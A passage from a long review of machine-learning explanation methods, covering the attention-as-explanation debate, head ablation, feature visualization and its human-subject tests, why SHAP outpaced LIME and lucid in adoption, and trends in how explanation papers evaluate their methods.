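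Jacovi and Goldberg traced part of the dispute to an unstated assumption that two models which make the same predictions must reason in the same way. Under this assumption, which they did not endorse, an imitator that makes the same predictions with different attention weights proves that attention is unfaithful. But if the assumption is false, the two models may reason differently, and both heatmaps could be accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg also criticized the habit of calling attention "inherently interpretable", which they regard as a claim that needs testing like any other.

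A plausible heatmap might still help people, but the evidence is mixed. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied only tasks where attention agreed well with other importance measures. Even so, their experiments with people led them to reject attention as a way to increase trust in a model and reliance on it. Strout and colleagues (2019), however, found that people finished a task faster with attention trained on human guidance than with random or ordinary attention. Their result supports training a model to highlight useful words, but not reading its ordinary attention weights as an explanation.

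### Attribution instead of attention

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought the debate had missed an obvious alternative to attention, namely attribution methods. Most papers used attention to show a developer which words mattered to a prediction, which is what attribution methods are designed to do. A gradient covers the whole calculation from the words to the output, whereas attention weights describe one step in the middle, after information from different words may already have mixed. Gradients also take little compute and need only one line of code.

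Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained models to put little attention weight on certain forbidden words, but the models still used those words to make predictions. Someone checking the heatmap for words that reveal a person's gender, for example, could wrongly conclude that the model ignored those words.

Bastings and Filippova also report a defence of attention from Vashishth and colleagues (2019), who pointed out that the critics had mostly studied text classification, where attention matters least. A translation model performs much worse when every word is given the same weight. But Ding and colleagues (2019) found that even in translation, attribution methods recovered word alignments better than attention did.

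This is a strong argument that attribution addresses the right question, but Bastings and Filippova acknowledged that it doesn't show the results are correct. They also thought attention's role inside a model was well worth studying for its own sake.

### Removing heads

Researchers can study that role by removing heads and measuring how the model's performance changes. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) switched off one head at a time in the part of a translation model that reads the source sentence. Only eight of the 96 heads made a statistically significant difference, and removing four of those improved the translations. But when they left just one head in the last layer connecting the translation to the source, the BLEU score fell by 13.56 points from 36.05. Bahdanau and colleagues' grids display this kind of connection, so they at least showed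 a type of attention that translation depends on.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian translation model and lost only 0.15 BLEU. The heads that survived longest had specialized roles, many of which made linguistic sense. This gives some support to catalogues like Clark and colleagues', because it ties recognizable patterns to the model's performance, which pictures alone could not do.

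Removing heads one at a time can also mislead. If two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, so both look useless. Michel and colleagues found that most heads in their translation model seemed dispensable individually. They could remove about 20% of all the heads without noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply after that. Kadem and Zheng (2026) add in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that setting a head's output to zero may push a model into a state it never normally enters. Some researchers therefore substitute the head's average output.

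### Attention maps after the debate

The critiques quickly affected how some researchers described their visualizations. Vig wrote in *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (April 2019) that attention can help to interpret a model's decisions. The June paper on the same tool has a similar sentence, but with a citation to Jain and Wallace and a warning that attention may be of limited value for explaining individual predictions.

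Pictures of attention weights remained popular. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that researchers often evaluate attention models by inspecting the weights by hand, and urges extreme care in drawing conclusions from them. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) lists plots of attention heads among the common techniques and expects the dispute to continue for some time. New tools also appeared, including *AttentionViz* (2023), which displays attention patterns across many inputs for both language and image transformers. Its evidence consists of example uses and expert feedback. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side of the dispute.

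More recent work tends to combine attention maps with interventions. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites Clark and colleagues' specialized heads, evidence that many heads can be removed, and newer causal studies in which a head's effect depends on context. Kadem and Zheng recommend using attention maps to form hypotheses, then testing them by changing the heads. These papers do not measure how often other researchers do this, so they cannot show that it has become normal practice.

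*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) combines attention maps with tests that remove heads. Its maps of a small theoretical model suggest that two alternatives to the softmax produce more specialized heads. The researchers then removed heads one by one and found that the model needed roughly one for each hidden feature in the data. The maps alone could not have shown this, because a head with a tidy pattern may contribute nothing to the output.

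## Feature visualization: images built to excite a neuron

Feature visualization builds an image that makes a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible, whereas saliency maps and attention weights concern a particular input. The images can be strange and striking, and they became some of the best-known pictures of what neural networks learn. Researchers later tested whether the images help people predict a neuron's behaviour and found that ordinary photographs helped at least as much.

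### Adjusting pixels instead of weights

Researchers also call the technique activation maximization. If a(x) is a neuron's activation on an image x, the aim is to find the image

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly uses the gradient to shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the quantity in brackets. This resembles training, except that it changes the pixels instead of the weights. Many image classifiers apply the same neuron at every position in an image. Researchers call this set of copies a channel, and they usually maximize its average activation.

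*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows that without the penalty, the image fills with noise and fine repeating patterns, which excite the neuron strongly but do not occur in real photographs. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. Layers that shrink the image as it passes through the network appear to be part of the cause, because they leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

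### How noise becomes a picture

Nobody has a formula for "natural", so researchers use substitutes called priors. One is jitter, which shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step. Suppose a filter has the weights +1, −1, +1, −1. Stripes that match it score 4 but score −4 when shifted by one pixel, so their average over many random shifts is 0. A broad bright patch scores nearly the same after a small shift. Jitter therefore removes patterns that work only at exact positions and keeps larger shapes. For most of their images, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and resized it by up to 5% at each of 2,560 steps.

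The program can also adjust waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to differences between neighbouring pixels. In photographs the fine waves are weaker, roughly in proportion to 1/f, where f is the frequency. The program can therefore store a number c for each wave and draw the wave with strength c/f. This multiplies both the effect of changing c and the gradient for c by 1/f. Compared with adjusting pixels directly, plain gradient ascent then slows a wave's growth 100 times as much when its frequency is ten times higher. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought the results looked much better, but they could not tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images.

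Stronger priors give more realistic pictures. Some programs restrict the search to images that a second network, trained on photographs, can produce. The results look almost like photographs, but it may be unclear which details came from the network under study and which from the prior.

Researchers often chose these techniques because the pictures looked better. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new priors because earlier versions of the method had "produced less recognizable images". According to *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), researchers refined the process to get the best-looking results and tuned most of the settings for a single network, Google's GoogLeNet.

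The network still contributes a great deal to these pictures. If a program uses the same priors for two neurons and draws curves for one and fur for the other, the difference must come from the neurons. But the researcher's priors do much to make both pictures legible, since without them the program draws noise for the same neurons. A recognizable picture is therefore weak evidence that the neuron responds to something a person would recognize.

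### The cat neuron

In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.*, Dean and Ng (2012) announced the Google project that produced the first of these images to reach a wide public. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) describe the network in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They trained it for three days on 1,000 machines, using single frames from 10 million YouTube videos. The frames had no labels, yet some neurons came to respond to faces, human bodies or cats. Rappler, a news site, quoted Dean and Ng's "amusement" at the cat neuron. The Los Angeles Times, in *Google's artificial brain watches YouTube, learns to see cats*, said that a computer could "come up with the concept of a cat on its own".

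Netimperative, a marketing news site, reported that the system identified cats with 74.8% accuracy. Answering "no" every time would have been right 64.8% of the time in the face test, and the cat test contained the same proportion of cats as the face test did of faces. The cat neuron was therefore only ten percentage points more accurate than a program that never reported a cat.

Le and colleagues printed a memorable image of a face, optimized to excite the neuron, beside the 48 test images that excited it most. They considered the two kinds of picture complementary, because the top test images may reflect noise and the optimization may get stuck on an image that is not the best one. Their accuracy tests were stronger evidence that the neuron responded to faces. The neuron was 81.7% accurate, compared with 74% for the best of 100,000 simple filters, a comparison that accounts for their having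 searched the network for its best neuron. When they removed images with faces from the training set and trained again, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%.

### DeepDream and the dumbbells

In June 2015, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post with images that a classifier scored highly for categories such as "banana". In the images for "dumbbell", the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and that visualization could help correct such mistakes.

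This is the most useful kind of demonstration because it suggests a specific fault that nobody had been looking for. But the post did not report a test for that fault. If arms raise the dumbbell score even slightly, an image built to maximize that score will tend to include them, even if the network recognizes a dumbbell well without them. A researcher could test for the fault by showing the network photographs of dumbbells on the floor and measuring how often it gets them wrong.

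The same post introduced the DeepDream images. The program starts from a photograph and changes it to maximize the sum of the squares of a chosen layer's activations, which strengthens whatever the layer already responds to. For an activation a, the gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so a neuron with an activation of 5 changes the image five times as strongly as an equally sensitive neuron with an activation of 1. If part of a cloud slightly excites neurons that respond to birds, each step makes that part more birdlike, which excites the neurons more. The network had been trained mostly on pictures of animals, so animals appeared throughout the images.

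Google released the code for DeepDream in July 2015. *Deepdream prototypes* (2015), an artist's page, describes making animations with it and mentions the "puppy slugs" for which DeepDream became famous. DeepDream showed that a classifier's weights contain enough information to generate detailed animal parts. It revealed less about how the network classifies an ordinary photograph, because the process exaggerates weak responses that might not affect the classification.

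### Diverse images and a map of activations

In its announcement of *Feature Visualization* (2017), Google said it could visualize what every neuron in GoogLeNet detects. The article itself, published in *Distill*, was more careful. Some of its examples were hand-picked, but an appendix showed images for every channel, so readers could check whether those examples were typical.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued that optimization has an advantage over photographs because it separates what causes a neuron to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. Dog eyes usually appear with dog faces, for example, so photographs alone may not show which of the two matters. They also warned that a single optimized image can mislead. The image for one channel showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When they generated several images at once and rewarded differences between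 them, some had no eyes, which suggested that the channel responded mainly to fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a texture and colour similar to the fur. The photographs were a necessary check because the reward for differences can itself add unrelated details, including eyes.

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues extended the method from single neurons to a whole layer. They ran a million photographs through GoogLeNet and recorded the layer's activations at one random position in each. They arranged these records on a flat map, with similar ones close together, and divided the map into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the records and built an image to match the average. The atlas looks like a collage in which animal heads give way to fur, legs, sand and water. Each cell is also labeled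 with the category it most supports.

The atlas led to a testable prediction. One cell that supported "great white shark" looked partly like the red stitching on a baseball, so Carter and colleagues pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale. The network then classified the photograph as "great white shark". They tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs, and about two in five photographs switched to the intended category. They compared these results with those from patches of random noise, to check that the switches were not caused by the patches covering the original object.

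This is good evidence that the atlas can suggest true hypotheses about a network. It is less clear that the pictures were needed, since the strongest category label on the baseball cell was "baseball", and a list of labels might have suggested the same patch. Carter and colleagues acknowledged that some comparisons produce no effective patch and that they had tested only one network. They also tried other ways of grouping the activations and rejected them partly because the images were "subjectively worse".

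### When the strongest response is a grey square

Even a perfect optimization can mislead, because the input that excites a neuron most may look nothing like the inputs it usually responds to. Leavitt and Morcos describe an example from Huszár (2017), in which a neuron responds to images of random static but its optimized image is a plain grey square.

Suppose a neuron measures how probable an image is as a sample of static, where each pixel varies independently around mid-grey. Mid-grey is the most likely value for every pixel, so the most probable single image is grey all over. But real static is almost never close to that image. If each pixel in a 10,000-pixel image typically differs from grey by one unit, the whole image typically lies √10,000 = 100 units from the grey square. Someone who saw only the grey square would conclude that the neuron detects blank surfaces, but anyone who saw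 the static images that excite it would immediately recognize that it detects static.

### Predicting what excites a neuron

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether feature visualizations help people predict a network's behaviour. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a GoogLeNet channel and nine that had the opposite effect. The images were either photographs or optimized images made with Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's method. Participants then had to pick which of two new photographs excited the channel more, so random guessing would be right half the time.

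The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with optimized images, so the images conveyed something about the channels. But with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time, and were faster and more confident. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, and experts in neural networks did no better than lay people.

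Borowski and colleagues also compared randomly chosen channels with ones selected because they looked easy to interpret, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Cherry-picking therefore does not seem to be the main problem, although a study this small could have missed a modest effect.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the images people had to judge were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that the method is meant to explain how a network handles natural images. This is a fair answer for most uses, but it does not address the claim that optimized images are better at separating causes from coincidences.

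After reviewers and audiences raised that claim, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested it in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the channel more. Someone who knew that a channel responded to eyes, for instance, should choose the copy with the eyes uncovered. The main results came from 250 online participants, 50 for each type of reference image.

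| Task and reference images | Optimized images | Photographs | No images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, first experiment | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| Same task, second experiment | 72% | 91% | Not tested |
| Same task with one reference image | 64% | 73% | Not tested |
| Choose between two covered copies | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

People did better in the covering task with optimized images than with none, but photographs helped just as much. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible gave the right answer 63% of the time, without any reference images. Two of the researchers, who knew the task thoroughly, did only slightly better than the online participants, so inattention does not explain the low scores. However, the covering squares had a fixed size and may have been too crude to test fine distinctions, such as an eye versus a face.

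In 2023 Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the original task on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. Photographs helped participants more than optimized images did in every network where the researchers compared the two. A network trained to resist adversarial examples produced better optimized images than the standard version, but photographs still helped much more. For two networks, the researchers also made the task slightly harder by choosing photographs that drew slightly less extreme responses. Accuracy fell almost to chance with optimized images and dropped sharply with photographs. Even photographs therefore give people only a limited idea of what a neuron does across its normal range.

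### Different paths through the network

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, studied the problem without human participants. They reasoned that if an optimized image of a cat explains how a network recognizes cats, it should excite many of the same neurons in the earlier layers as a photograph of a cat. They tested this on the final layer of GoogLeNet, where each unit's correct meaning is known. For every earlier layer, they measured how closely the activations for an optimized image matched those for photographs of the same category. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same category and 0 the similarity between photographs of different categories.

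Through the first two-thirds of the network, the score was close to 0, meaning that an optimized image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of pizza as to photographs of cats. Similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimized image may differ from photographs in basic details such as texture, but they argue that it should match in the middle layers, which are supposed to respond to parts of objects. Their result concerns images for whole categories, so it does not directly test images for neurons inside the network, which account for most of the method's use in research.

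Someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations become misleading while its behaviour on photographs barely changes.

They argue on theoretical grounds that knowing where a function is highest and lowest reveals little about the rest of it. Take two functions of a number x between 0 and 1, x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰. Both rise steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so visualizing their highest and lowest points would give identical results. At x = 0.5, though, the first is about 0.001 and the second about 0.999.

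Geirhos and colleagues proved that the same problem affects broad classes of functions, including neural networks. For any rule that predicts a unit's response from its highest and lowest points, there is a network with those points for which the rule is off by at least half the unit's range on some input, so always guessing the midpoint would do no worse. Like the impossibility theorem for attribution methods, this result describes only the worst case. It also suggests that looking at inputs that produce middling responses would partly help. Photographs can include such inputs, an advantage that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert noted in 2017.

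### Pairing the images with photographs

The strongest defence of *Feature Visualization* is that it never recommended relying on optimized images alone. It checked the images against photographs and concluded that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". A few months later, Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) described the earlier work as "missing something important", namely how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice. Much of the criticism therefore applies to readers who took the pictures as complete explanations.

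The defence does not show that optimized images add anything to the photographs. In the covering task, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues gave one group four optimized images and five photographs, and this group did no better than those who saw only one kind of image. Optimized images may still help researchers come up with ideas, as the baseball patch did, but the task did not measure this. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always alongside other methods.

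People still found the images persuasive after the first experiments. *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, an AI safety course project from about October 2021, calls the technique "one of the most revealing insights" about image networks in recent years and says it suggests people might understand how these networks work. By then, Google's Lucid software and OpenAI's Microscope website had made it easy to create or browse the images.

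Feature visualization is still used on newer models. The blog post *playing with vision embeddings* applies it to DINOv3, an image model that Meta released in August 2025. DINOv3 turns each image into a list of 384 numbers, and the post's program builds an image for any chosen direction in the space of those numbers, which need not correspond to a single neuron. The program crops and alters the image at every step, partly to suppress the fine noise that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described. It also generates the image through an untrained network and penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which the post describes as tricks "to make the images look nicer".

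## Why these methods spread: demonstrations weighed against other causes

Feature visualization produced some of the most admired pictures in machine learning, but few people install its software. People download SHAP, which usually produces a bar chart, millions of times a month. If vivid demonstrations had decided which tools people adopted, the download counts should look quite different. The rival explanations are low resource requirements, good software, mathematical theory and outside pressure.

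### The same pattern in images, text and graphs

Chaszczewicz describes a three-stage pattern in the history of explanation methods. Researchers first present a method in a simple setting, with no guarantee that it will help with real tasks. Others then test it more thoroughly and find serious faults. Further tests give conflicting results, so nobody can tell users which version to choose. Image heatmaps and attention weights both followed this pattern.

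Chaszczewicz's third case, graph explainers, is the most useful for judging the role of pictures. A graph neural network makes predictions about linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule. In 2019 Ying and colleagues introduced GNNExplainer, which searches for the small part of a graph that most influences a prediction. They tested whether it could find a pattern, such as a house shape, that they had planted in artificial graphs. Later researchers reused these graphs or close variants.

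In 2021 Faber and colleagues showed how such tests could mislead. A network that has to tell graphs with pattern A from graphs with pattern B can look only for B and answer "A" whenever B is missing. An explainer that does not highlight A is then correct, but the test marks it wrong. Amara and colleagues (2022) found that simple baselines such as PageRank, which scores the nodes of a graph without using the neural network, almost always beat the specialized explainers on the early datasets. Later comparisons gave conflicting results on whether plain gradients or a method designed for graphs worked best.

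Graph explainers had numerical tests from the start and still had the same problem, so the problem does not depend on persuasive pictures. A weak benchmark can also make a method look better than it is.

The pattern describes only three cases, which Chaszczewicz chose to illustrate it, and leaves out any methods that did not fit it. Chaszczewicz also goes too far in stating that none of the early saliency methods had a quantitative evaluation, since Selvaraju and colleagues had tested Guided Grad-CAM with people. On why the methods spread, Chaszczewicz notes that saliency maps were easy to implement and that demand for transparency and accountability keeps explanation methods in use despite their known limits.

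### What download counts show

code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage*, part of a French government catalogue of open-source software, lists monthly downloads for Python packages. Ecosyste.ms' *lucid* page gives the same figure for Google's feature visualization software. The counts are undated snapshots, so only large differences mean much.

| Package | What it provides | Downloads in one month | Source |
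|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Shapley values for any model | 6,773,090 | code.gouv.fr |
| LIME | Local linear explanations for any classifier | 371,995 | code.gouv.fr |
| Captum | Attribution methods for neural networks | 228,803 | code.gouv.fr |
| lucid | Feature visualization | 398 | Ecosyste.ms |
| torch-dreams | Feature visualization | 373 | Ecosyste.ms |

Two other counters have SHAP figures that are easier to date. In 2025, ClickHouse's *shap* page showed 7.5 million downloads in the previous month and 301 million in total. A copy of a package leaderboard's *shap* page, saved in May 2026, showed 12.3 million downloads in 30 days. The counters may use different methods, so the rise may not accurately measure growth.

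Download counts do not show how many people use a tool. Automated systems may download a package again every time they rebuild a program, and installing other software that needs the package also downloads it. The French catalogue lists 298 packages that depend on SHAP and 64 that depend on LIME. The counts also leave out researchers who plot attention weights or gradients with their own code. Even a perfect count of users would not show why they chose a tool.

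SHAP's lead over LIME is hard to explain if demonstrations decided which methods spread. LIME came out a year earlier and had the husky example, one of the best known in the field. The main argument for SHAP was a theorem, yet SHAP has about 18 times as many downloads as LIME.

Users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, can star a project to bookmark it or show approval. Ecosyste.ms lists 5,416 stars for Captum, only slightly more than the 4,702 for the feature visualization library lucid, but Captum has about 575 times as many downloads. This is partly because lucid depends on TensorFlow, which many researchers have abandoned, and had gone more than four years without a new release. But torch-dreams, a newer feature visualization library with a release within the previous year, was no more popular than lucid. Many users probably want to know why a model made a particular prediction, which feature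 visualization does not show.

### Cost, software and axioms

A method can require too much computation to be practical, whatever its merits. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed more than thirty people at about twenty organisations. Slides for the paper describe methods that identify the training examples behind a prediction as "computationally infeasible to deploy at scale". The most common technique was scoring the importance of inputs, usually with Shapley values.

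Shapley values also take a lot of computation in the general case. Calculating them exactly from the formula requires considering every set of inputs, and n inputs have 2^n sets. Twenty inputs give about a million sets, and thirty give about a billion. In a University of Washington thesis, Hugh Chen notes that Shapley values caught on because of their mathematical properties, even though computing them is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case.

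The SHAP package removed much of this obstacle. Its page on PyPI, the public library of Python software, describes a fast, exact algorithm for models made of many decision trees, which companies often use for tables of data. Gradient methods do not work on such models. Once a user has trained a model, three lines of code produce a chart that explains a prediction, and a few more produce charts for the whole dataset. The page also shows a similar chart for a sentence from a film review. Captum, a collection of attribution methods for PyTorch networks, also offers ready-made code, and its PyPI page, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, uses a toy model as the first example for new users.

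Ready software and demonstrations are not entirely separate causes, because every SHAP user can make a persuasive picture of their own model in seconds and show it to colleagues. Some of the package's success may come from these charts, although the people making them did not have to find a striking example like the husky.

SHAP's theory probably also helped it spread. *A Literature Review on Applications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* finds that applied work relies heavily on SHAP and LIME, and attributes the preference for SHAP to its stability and mathematical guarantees. But Chaszczewicz cites research in which SHAP was also unstable, so it may be less stable than its reputation suggests.

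### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues also recorded which methods people chose when two charts explaining the same prediction conflicted. The 25 participants, about half from universities and half from companies, picked Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time.

In 33% of cases, participants chose a method because of its theory or how recently its paper had appeared, regardless of what the chart showed. In 32%, they picked the chart that better matched their intuition, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suited tables of data. Plausible charts therefore influenced choices, but so did reputation and habit. The study may have drawn attention to theory by giving participants links to each method's paper.

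Fourteen participants had encountered conflicting explanations in their own work. Half of them used personal rules to choose between methods, such as ease of implementation, recent publication or good documentation. Only two suggested using a measure of faithfulness.

Users do notice faults that they can check for themselves. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. Many had tried methods such as LIME and SHAP but were uneasy about them, mostly because the explanations were unstable and the methods were hard to understand. One data scientist in finance called LIME "highly volatile" but found SHAP consistent, a difference that could help explain SHAP's lead. Users can easily check consistency by running a tool twice, but a consistent explanation can still be unfaithful to the model.

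Practitioners also need explanations to win over other people. Interviewees told Hong and colleagues that they had to earn the trust of managers, specialists and customers. One, who was building a model for intensive care, doubted that doctors would ever use it without an explanation. A chart can win this trust whether or not it is faithful to the model, so an organisation may keep using a method because it is persuasive.

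Later interviews suggest that the choice of tools remained unsettled. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024) found that SHAP and LIME were in frequent use among 14 practitioners at 11 companies, but that industry had no standard approach. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023), a study of 18 people who worked with text at one large technology company, describes even self-declared experts as "perpetual intermediates" who would benefit from regular teaching about the methods while they work.

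These studies are small, and Hong's and Habiba's teams recruited participants mainly through personal contacts and referrals, so the studies show some of the reasons people give but not how common those reasons are. People may also forget, or prefer not to admit, that an attractive picture persuaded them.

### Regulators, funders and reviewers

Official demand for explainable AI came too late to account for the first wave of methods, from 2013 and 2014. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and began to apply it in 2018. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced its explainable AI programme in 2016.

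The law and the funding could still have expanded the audience later. But according to *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, most explanation tools in use in 2019 served engineers debugging a model, not the people its decisions affected. This suggests a legal duty to explain decisions was not the main reason for using them. Regulation mattered more in some industries. A data engineer at a bank told Hong and colleagues about having to convince a risk officer that a model would not introduce bias. Even there, the law does not explain why SHAP overtook LIME, because the GDPR does not prescribe a method.

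Reviewers may also have asked for explanation figures, and authors may have added them because they expected such requests. This is plausible but still a conjecture. Some machine learning conferences publish their reviews, so researchers could count these requests and check whether authors responded by adding a heatmap.

### Distill, a journal of interactive figures

*Distill*, which ran from 2016 to 2021 and published *Feature Visualization* and *Zoom In*, was meant to change how researchers communicate. Its *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid* argues that interactive diagrams can communicate in ways that a static page cannot. In *Distill*, Nielsen (2017) announced the formal launch and wrote that readers would become users who worked directly with machine learning models.

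By August 2018, the journal Distill had published 12 papers and attracted over a million readers (Distill, 2018). Its papers averaged 23 citations each, which would have put it in the top 2% of journals by that measure, although the editors called the comparison somewhat unfair because a high average is easier to maintain with so few papers. Several articles linked to notebooks, web pages where readers could run and change the code. About 3% of those articles' readers, or just over 6,000 people, opened one.

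Distill's volunteer editors stopped publishing in July 2021 because they were burnt out and no longer believed a journal was needed, not because they lacked readers. The editors wrote in their farewell article (Distill, 2021) that they had often spent 50 hours or more improving a single early article. They also had to mentor authors and then decide whether to reject them, and critics complained that the journal published too many articles by its own editors. They thought the main obstacle to more articles of this kind was the effort and the unusual mix of scientific and design skills required.

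The effort of producing the most vivid demonstrations helps to explain why they did not become everyday tools. A *Distill* article could take more than a week of an editor's time in addition to the authors' own work, while a SHAP chart takes one line of code once the values have been computed.

### Witnesses, portable images and demos

In *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), Shapin and Schaffer describe how Robert Boyle won support for his seventeenth-century experiments on air. Few people could watch them, so Boyle published detailed reports and engravings that let readers feel they had been present. Shapin and Schaffer call this virtual witnessing. *Distill*'s notebooks let readers repeat an experiment, but about 97% of readers relied on the article. Even those who ran the code might only have reproduced the picture, without testing whether it explained the network.

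Bruno Latour argued in the 1980s that scientific images are powerful because people can move them from place to place unchanged and combine them. SHAP's force plot, which shows inputs pushing a prediction up or down, fits this description. Lundberg and colleagues introduced it in a 2018 paper on preventing low blood oxygen during surgery. The SHAP package now draws the same chart for house prices, and users can turn many of these charts sideways and stack them to show a whole dataset. In the surgical study, five anaesthetists made better predictions when they saw the model's output with explanations. Chaszczewicz points out that the study never tested the model's output alone, so the explanations may not have contributed to the improvement. People who see the chart in another field can't learn about this weakness from the chart itself.

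Claude Rosental, who studies technology demos, argues that they attract partners and money as well as proving claims. DeepDream attracted artists, who did not need its images to explain anything, so its fame was a poor guide to its value as an interpretability tool. Two DeepDream packages on Ecosyste.ms had only 76 and 20 downloads in a month.

### How strong the causal claim is

The evidence is much stronger for some versions of the claim than for others.

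| Claim | Strength | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations made methods widely known | Strong | *Distill*'s million readers and press coverage of the cat neuron |
| Plausible explanations influence the choice of method | Moderate | Intuition decided about a third of choices in Krishna and colleagues' small study |
| Demonstrations caused people to start using a method | Weak | The pictures came before wide use, but so did other causes |
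| The most vivid demonstrations produced the most-used tools | Contradicted | SHAP is far ahead of LIME, and Captum far ahead of lucid |

The availability of ready-made software is a better-supported explanation for SHAP's lead, because it accounts for the package's low cost and wide reach, and because practitioners name ease of use among their reasons. But the evidence is only correlational. To separate the causes more cleanly, the maintainers of a new package could run an experiment in which half the visitors to its page see a striking example and the other half see a plain description of the same method, then compare how many in each group install the package and still use it months later.

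## What the critiques changed in practice

By 2020, critics had tested most of the popular explanation methods and found faults in nearly all of them. Over the same years, researchers who proposed new methods became more likely to support them with measurements, although many of these measured how plausible an explanation looked. Researchers who apply the methods in other fields changed less. In medical imaging, where a misleading heatmap could affect a diagnosis, heatmaps remain popular, and many studies publish them without reporting any checks on them.

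### Papers that introduce new methods

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that looked reasonable. Another 58% measured some property of the explanations and 22% included a user study, with some papers doing both.

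The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. An earlier review by Nunes and Jannach found that only 21% of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 contained any evaluation beyond toy examples. Nauta and colleagues conclude that evaluation is maturing, but they acknowledge that their choice of conferences may explain part of the difference. Even if the improvement is real, the critiques may not have caused it, since a growing field may raise its standards anyway.

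The kind of measurement matters as much as the number. Of the papers with measurements, 73 measured only one property, most often whether the explanation agreed with what people already knew or believed. Nauta and colleagues also catalogued the tests in a slightly larger set of 361 papers, including some that only applied or evaluated existing methods. About 60 papers compared explanations with the answer an expert would expect, and about 30 deleted inputs in order of importance and tracked the change in the model's output. Only five randomized the model's weights to see whether the explanation changed.

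Five is low partly because Adebayo and colleagues published their randomization tests only in 2018, and because such tests do not suit every kind of explanation. Even so, the most common measurement, agreement with experts' expectations, tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Two estimates of how often people test explanations

A later count by Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found evidence from human studies in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. This is far below Nauta and colleagues' 22%, mostly because the two teams counted different things.

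| | Nauta and colleagues | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the total | 312 that introduced a method at twelve conferences | 18,254 with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract |
| Papers checked for a human study | All 312 | 253 with certain phrases about human testing in the title or abstract |
| Share with a human study | 22% | 0.7% |

The larger total includes papers that only apply an existing method, for example to predict crop yields, and whose authors may see no reason to test it again. Suh and colleagues also counted a paper as having no human study if its title and abstract lacked their search phrases, which included "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", a very common term. The true share is therefore probably higher than 0.7%, though Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise it only to 7%.

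Some of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the system explainable.

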